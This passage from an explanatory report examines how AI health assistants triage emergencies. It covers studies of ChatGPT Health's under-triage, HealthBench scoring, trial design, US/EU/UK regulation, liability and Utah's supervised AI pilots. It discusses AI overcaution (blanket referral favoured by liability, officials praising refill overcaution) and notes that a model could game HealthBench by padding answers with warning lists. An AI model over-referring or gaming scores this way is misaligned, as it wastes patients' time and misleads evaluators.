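The replies behind the 50% were mostly sensible, so it supports the original 52% less than it appears to. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the person couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation on a scale that had no level between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so they scored "today" as the latter. Every under-triaged free reply was of this kind. A scale with a same-day level would have avoided much of the problem.

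Across all 720 free replies, 60% made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included at least one question for the person. Software counted these by searching for key phrases, so the shares are approximate. The test treated the first reply as final, although in a real conversation the person could take a missing reading or answer a question, and the assistant could then revise its advice.

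Letting a model answer freely can also raise its score. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded from these results that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew that general claim after the second study pointed the other way.

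They also had a doctor review some of the free replies, deliberately including difficult ones. The doctor rated 20 of 23 as safe. The doctor's own view of the right level fell within the official range for only six of 15 replies where the doctor's label had differed from that range or from both judges. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. Since 28 of the original 33 misses concern this patient, the 52% depends largely on a judgement doctors can disagree about.

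None of this shows that ChatGPT Health was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. In the original study, it recognised that the diabetic patient's results pointed to ketoacidosis but still chose "within 24–48 hours" in five of 16 responses. The six other models never made that mistake, but they saw only the basic version of the vignette, which ChatGPT Health also got right. It missed one of the four emergencies in their basic versions. That 25% is the fairest comparison with the other models' 17%, but it understates how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, because the basic version was the only one of 16 in which it sent the symptoms-only asthma patient to hospital.

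Together, the two studies support the narrow conclusion that, in January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma to see a doctor within two days when it had to answer without asking questions. How often it under-triages emergencies in ordinary use is unknown. To estimate this better, Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice.

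### OpenAI's reply and later models

OpenAI raised a similar objection. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a single recommendation based on one message.

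The objection is fair if the assistant does ask questions, but in CARE-Bench, models asked one in only a fifth to a third of the rounds that called for it. OpenAI has the conversations that could show how often ChatGPT Health asks and what it advises afterwards. Publishing those rates by level of urgency would be a stronger reply.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians compared replies by a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the model missed red flags or a needed referral less often than the physicians did, and less often failed to ask for context. This is encouraging, but an assistant that referred everyone would also never miss a needed referral, and the post gives no rates of under-triage or over-triage.

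The Mount Sinai team said in February that it would keep evaluating updated versions, but no independent retest of a later version of ChatGPT Health appears to have been published by early December 2026. The models in the Australian replication are also no longer the newest. The 52% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for today's assistants, and there is no published figure to replace it.

### What HealthBench rewards

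OpenAI measures its models' health answers mainly with HealthBench, its own open-source test. Physicians wrote criteria for good replies to realistic health conversations, and a reply earns points for each one it meets. *Medmarks* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria in all. The HealthBench Consensus subset uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviour such as emergency referral, and HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult examples.

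Two of HealthBench's seven themes are directly relevant to blanket referral. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the emergency-referral theme treats both failing to escalate and escalating needlessly as mistakes, and the context-seeking theme tests whether a model asks for important details that are missing. So in principle, HealthBench penalises an assistant that sends everyone to hospital.

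The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and are out of 100.

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 95.5 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Without the adjustment, in triage, a model could gain points by adding a long list of warning signs to every answer. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points on the main test after the adjustment and by 1.2 points before it, so about two-thirds of the adjusted gain reflects shorter replies. Scores for the newest models also need some care, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company corrected that model's HealthBench results in September after finding a mistake in the test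 setup.

These HealthBench totals combine all seven themes and both kinds of error, so a developer can't use them to choose between a rule and blanket referral. The benchmark also scores only one reply to a fixed conversation, so a model gets credit for asking a good question without having to use the answer.

A model's results can differ widely between two tests. In an earlier OpenAI chart, gpt-5-thinking-mini made errors 1.4% of the time on the urgent cases in HealthBench Consensus, compared with 20.6% for the older GPT-4o. The Mount Sinai team's log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health as a thinking version of gpt-5-mini, apparently the same model or a closely related one. In the Mount Sinai test, it missed half of the emergency responses.

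### How many emergencies a test needs

By the rule of three, a test can rule out a miss rate above 1% only if it includes about 300 different true emergencies and the assistant misses none of them. If 1% of the people who write to an assistant have an emergency, finding 300 takes about 30,000 users.

Even then, a good assistant could easily fail. If its true miss rate is 0.2%, it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 300 emergencies. A larger test can allow for a few chance misses.

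| True emergencies | Misses allowed | Chance that an assistant with a 0.2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 55% |
| 475 | 1 | 75% |
| 630 | 2 | 87% |

All three versions rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence. The developer has to choose one before seeing any results, because adding cases after a miss until the results improve would invalidate that confidence level.

A 1% limit is also too strict for some complaints. The Ottawa ankle rule misses about 2% of fractures even when clinicians apply it, so an assistant using it would almost certainly fail, although the rule is good enough for many people. The limit should be based on the agreed ratio of harms. If a 5% miss rate is acceptable for ankles, a test with 300 fractures can allow up to eight misses, and an assistant that misses 2% has about an 85% chance of passing. The same assistant would have only a 30% chance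 of passing the smaller study suggested earlier, which has 60 fractures and allows no misses.

### The missing trial

Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, calls real-world triage the "litmus test" for these tools in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Some evidence of this kind comes from a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Xi (2026) on the website 2 Minute Medicine, of users' intentions and the care they actually sought after an AI symptom assessment. Users became less uncertain and used services more appropriately. But a change in people's intentions can't show whether blanket referral would have been safer, or how many diagnoses each policy would miss.

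No one appears to have published a trial that gives real users either a rule-based assistant or blanket referral and then follows both groups. Twisted ankles would be a good subject for a first trial because the decision rule for them is well validated and a late diagnosis rarely does lasting damage.

It would take two studies. Measuring how many fractures the assistant misses requires an X-ray for everyone, whereas measuring avoided visits requires that people be free to stay at home. In the first study, about 2,000 people with ankle injuries would answer the assistant's questions and then all have an X-ray. At a fracture rate of 15%, that gives the 300 fractures needed. If the assistant passes, the second study could work like this:

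1. **Enrolment.** Adults whom the Ottawa rule covers agree to take part when they ask about an ankle injury. Before giving any advice, the assistant asks what they would do without it.
2. **Red flags.** Everyone answers the same questions about red flags. Anyone who has one gets an urgent referral and does not enter the comparison.
3. **Random assignment.** Software assigns each remaining person to the rule or to blanket referral. The first group gets advice based on its answers to the rule's questions, and the second is told to have an X-ray. A person who comes back about the same injury stays in the same group.
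4. **Follow-up.** Researchers contact everyone after ten days and again after three months, and check hospital records for visits, fractures and operations. They also offer an X-ray to a random sample of people in both groups who have not had one.
5. **Review.** Clinicians who don't know which group a person was in decide whether a late diagnosis caused harm. An independent committee sees these cases as they arise and can stop the trial.

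The next table shows what such a trial might find with 2,000 people in each group, assuming that 15% have a fracture, that the rule has its usual sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 40%, and that 69% of people follow advice to go, as in the Yorkshire data. Another assumption is that 10% of the people the rule clears go anyway, and that none of them has a fracture.

| | Blanket referral | Rule |
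|---|---|---|
| People advised to have an X-ray | 2,000 | 1,314 |
| People who go | 1,380 | 976 |
| Fractures found promptly | 207 | 203 |
| Fractures missed because the assistant cleared the person | 0 | 6 |
| Fractures missed because the person ignored the advice | 93 | 91 |

The rule saves 404 visits and delays the diagnosis of four more fractures. About 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall in visits this large, so almost all the other participants are included to check for harm. Even with 2,000 people per group, the comparison could not reliably distinguish 93 late diagnoses from 97, so the first study has to measure the assistant's own misses separately.

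Most late diagnoses in both groups come from people who don't go, so a small change in behaviour could reverse the result. If people took advice more seriously after answering questions about their own ankle, so that 71% of those flagged went instead of 69%, the rule would find more fractures promptly than blanket referral. Neither an accuracy test nor a test on written cases can detect this change in behaviour.

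A third group could speak to a nurse by telephone, to compare the assistant with usual human triage. England would be a practical place for this, because researchers there have already linked NHS 111 calls to hospital records. Pulse also reports that the government plans an AI feature in the NHS app for non-urgent enquiries by 2028.

It would be much harder to justify assigning people with chest pain or a severe headache to stay at home on an untested assistant's advice. The assistant could instead run silently alongside a nurse line, receiving the same answers as the nurse and recording its recommendation. Callers would follow the nurse's advice, so the assistant's mistakes wouldn't affect them. Researchers could then compare what the nurse, the assistant and blanket referral each recommended with what happened to each caller.

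## Approving, supervising and updating the assistant

An assistant that has done well in tests may still need a regulator's approval before the public can use it. Whether it does depends mostly on the country and on what the developer says the assistant is for.

### US law on advice to patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions. To be exempt, software must work with medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional check the basis for them.

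A chatbot that advises patients fails the last two conditions, however good its rule is. The same chatbot advising a registered nurse might qualify if the nurse could see the findings and the rule behind each recommendation. This is easier when a separate program applies the rule. Even then, it is unclear whether the chatbot would qualify for urgent decisions. According to National Law Review, the FDA removed most of its earlier language that treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, but left it in at least one place.

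An assistant may not need approval even if it doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA also lists types of software on which it does not intend to enforce device rules, because they pose a lower risk. One is a questionnaire about signs and symptoms that recommends the most suitable type of health care facility. Another is a symptom checklist that lists possible conditions and advises when to consult a professional.

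An assistant that asks the Ottawa questions fits these descriptions fairly well, with some gaps. Home is not a health care facility, so advice to stay home, which is the riskiest kind, is the least clearly covered. The list dates back to at least 2016 and describes questionnaires, whereas a language model can ask anything and answer in its own words. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the 2026 guidance does not directly address medical chatbots either.

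Extra features can also remove an assistant from the list. The FDA says elsewhere that the policy covers help with self-management that includes no specific treatment suggestions, so naming a painkiller and a dose could disqualify it. Analysing a phone photo of the ankle could too, since the FDA counts any image processed for a medical purpose as a medical image.

A US developer may therefore be able to release a triage assistant without showing any regulator how many emergencies it misses. This could change. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes rating each function by how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the second scale as running from non-directive information,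 through information that directs action, to fully autonomous action.

Triage advice directs what people do, and a wrong "stay at home" can be fatal, so such advice would probably rank well above general health information. The paper also suggests stronger controls on software for patients, who are less able than clinicians to spot an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But the paper is not even draft guidance, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper's ideas for monitoring after release may need new legal powers. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

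### EU and UK law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exception for symptom questionnaires, and it applies whether a patient or a clinician uses the software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An assistant for ankle injuries might stay in class IIa, but one for chest pain would be hard to keep out of class III. The EU's AI Act treats devices that need outside assessment as high-risk and adds duties such as logging and human oversight. EU institutions have been revising both laws, so a developer should check the current classes and deadlines.

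Great Britain still uses rules based on an older EU directive, which have let many symptom checkers enter the market in class I, the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The government has proposed moving much of this software into higher classes. RAPS's *Recon*, a regulatory news briefing, reports that the UK has also published recommendations for regulating AI in medicine, but these don't change the current requirements for developers.

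In both places, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. A general-purpose chatbot with no medical claims usually falls outside the rules, even if millions of people ask it about symptoms. The UK regulator thinks a language model developed or adapted for medical purposes is probably a device. The same model could therefore give the same advice about an ankle injury in two products, and only one of them would need approval.

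### Liability for each kind of error

To win damages, an injured person generally has to show that the company was careless and that this caused the injury. Someone who was having a stroke and was told to stay at home has a serious injury and a written record of the advice. An unnecessary hospital visit for a sprain takes up an evening and perhaps some money, which is rarely worth a lawsuit. Other patients who waited longer because of that visit would not know whom to blame.

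Newer rules do little to correct this imbalance. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers death and injury, but not purely financial loss. In the US, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its AI. This protects patients well, but if applied to a triage assistant, it would make the company pay for missed cases while unneeded visits would still cost it almost nothing.

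Legal blame can therefore differ widely from harm. In the trial imagined earlier, the two policies left almost the same number of fractures undiagnosed, but only the six people the rule wrongly cleared would have an obvious claim. A company mainly concerned with avoiding lawsuits would choose blanket referral despite the extra visits.

Supervisors can also encourage overcaution. Utah officials describe a prescription-refill system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good" in *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board. Overcaution about a refill usually means that a doctor reviews the request, but in triage it can mean a night in an emergency department. A regulator that sets a limit on under-triage should therefore set one on over-triage too.

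### Utah's acne pilot

Utah can suspend parts of state law for a limited time so that a company can test an AI service. Its October 2026 agreement with Nolla allows the company's AI, for one year, to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The AI can choose only from approved treatment pathways and can prescribe only creams and other topical medicines. State permission does not settle the service's status under federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review first.

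The company releases the system in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's post, reports two physicians for each of the first 100 patients, at least weekly reviews in the second stage, and then a 10% sample each month plus every escalation or side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

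These conditions are reasonable for acne creams. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious event, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, but a cream is unlikely to cause serious harm. The agreement target is not very demanding, since Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

### Staged release for triage

The same conditions would not work for triage. If 1% of users have an emergency, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 users will have one. The first 500 would include about five emergencies, and an assistant that caught all five could still miss 45% of emergencies. An assistant that missed every emergency could also reach 99% agreement with physicians if it agreed with them about everyone else.

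Agreement is also a poor target because clinicians often disagree about urgency, as they did over NHS 111 calls. Each stage should therefore end after a set number of emergencies confirmed by outcomes. It should also run separately for each complaint, so that a good record on ankle injuries doesn't let an assistant skip supervision on head injuries. Utah's refill pilot, run by Doctronic, works similarly, with physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

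Timing matters more too. A pharmacy can hold a prescription until a doctor approves it, and a patient can stop using a cream after a weekly review finds a mistake. A weekly review of someone sent home with a bleed in the skull comes too late. After a silent run alongside nurses, a triage version could use these stages:

| Stage | What the person receives | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Held advice | Referrals at once, but advice to stay at home only after approval | A clinician, within minutes, day and night |
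| Call-back | All advice at once | A clinician phones everyone cleared, within hours |
| Sampling | All advice at once | Clinicians phone a sample of those cleared, and researchers check hospital records |

Clinicians save a lot of time if they check only the advice to stay at home before it is sent. The GPs in Anderson and Roland's study cost about £28 per case. At that rate, checking the 343 people whom the rule clears in the group of 1,000 with injured ankles would cost about £9,600, compared with £28,000 for checking everyone. Clinicians should still review some of the referrals, or nobody will notice over-triage.

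A purely random sample is inefficient in the last stage. Suppose 10,000 people use the assistant in a month, 100 have an emergency, and the assistant misses five of them. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of the five. Sampling only people the assistant cleared, with more drawn from those close to the threshold, finds more misses for the same work.

### Finding people wrongly told to stay at home

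Nolla's patients complete weekly check-ins, and the company sends the state monthly reports on outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about an injured ankle may never return to report that it was broken.

Waiting for complaints is therefore not enough. About three months into the refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. That is fairly reassuring for refills that a clinician had authorised one by one. The same record would be weak evidence that a triage assistant was safe, because its users may not know that the advice was wrong.

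The company has to look for these people itself, preferably through a safety team that does not report to the product's managers. It can ask users for contact details and consent before giving advice, then message them once a missed diagnosis would have become clear. That might be the next day for a head injury, ten days for an ankle injury and three months for a suspected clot.

People who become seriously ill may not reply. Suppose the assistant clears 10,000 people, 6,000 reply, and 18 of those report a fracture. If the other 4,000 have the same risk, the assistant missed 30 fractures in all. If their risk is three times as high, it missed 54. Phoning 1,000 of the 4,000, chosen at random, would find about three fractures in the first case and nine in the second.

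Hospital and death records can cover people who never answer follow-up questions, but a chatbot company would need to know users' identities and get their permission to link those records to its conversations, and some users will refuse. Emergency departments can help by asking patients with a late diagnosis whether an assistant had told them to stay at home. Hospitals can't calculate a miss rate from these reports because they don't know how many people the assistant cleared correctly, but the reports can reveal a dangerous question or rule within days.

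### When to suspend a rule

A single missed fracture does not show that an ankle rule has stopped working, since even clinicians using it miss some. But the assistant should never clear someone who reported a red flag, so even one such case is a failure. The developer should decide before release how to respond to each signal.

| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant clears someone who reported a red flag | A bug or a misread message | Suspend the rule at once and contact anyone affected |
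| Misses exceed the agreed limit | The rule does not suit these users, or they misreport findings | Suspend the rule and review the cases |
| The share of people cleared jumps within a week | A change in the model, the questions or the users | Hold advice to stay at home for approval until someone explains the jump |
| The rule clears almost nobody | Users report findings they don't have | Withdraw the rule, since its questions spare nobody a visit |

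The limit on misses has to allow for chance. At a residual risk of 0.9%, a developer should expect about nine fractures among 1,000 people cleared. Suspending the rule at 16 or more missed fractures gives a 2% chance of suspending a rule that works as expected and a 71% chance of suspending one whose miss rate has doubled. With a new group of 1,000 every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises to about 23%, so the developer may want a slightly higher limit.

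Suspending a rule also has drawbacks. If the assistant refers everyone with an ankle injury during the review, 340 more people without a fracture are sent for an X-ray for every 1,000 patients, so the review needs a deadline. The review should not require shutting down the whole assistant. According to Utah's slides, the Doctronic pilot dropped one drug from its list and continued with the others.

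### When the rule, the disease or the model changes

Researchers revise rules, as the Ottawa group did when it dropped the age item. The developer should name someone to watch for revisions and record which version of the rule produced each piece of advice. The developer can then use stored findings to count how many past users the new version would treat differently. If the revision adds a finding that nobody asked about, the program should count it as unknown. When a revision corrects a dangerous gap, the developer should contact people recently cleared under the old version if acting now could still help them.

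An outbreak can make a rule unsafe without any change to the software. In the COVID-19 study of NHS 111, 3% of callers died or needed organ support, as did 1.3% of those told to care for themselves or seek non-urgent help. If only 0.5% of all callers had been that ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would have put the risk in the second group at about 0.2%. If the highest acceptable risk for that group were 0.5%, the same questions would be acceptable in an ordinary winter but not in the pandemic. Developers should therefore review the pre-test probability whenever public health agencies report a sharp change in the prevalence of a disease, before missed cases accumulate.

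Replacing the language model is likely to be the most frequent change. If the model decides what care to advise, the developer has to repeat the whole test, including hundreds of true emergencies. If a separate program applies the rule, the developer can first run stored conversations through the old and new models. Clinicians can then check every finding on which the models differ and a sample of those on which they agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

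Stored conversations can't fully test a new model, because it may ask questions that the users were never asked, and nobody knows how they would have answered. The new version should therefore return to the held-advice stage for a while. Under Utah's agreement, a change to Nolla's approved methods or safety protocol also needs written approval signed by all parties.

Many developers rent their model from another company, which may update or retire it on its own schedule. They should lock the version they use, ask for notice of changes and keep the old version available as long as they can. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed testing, the assistant should go back to referring people when only the untested version would clear them.
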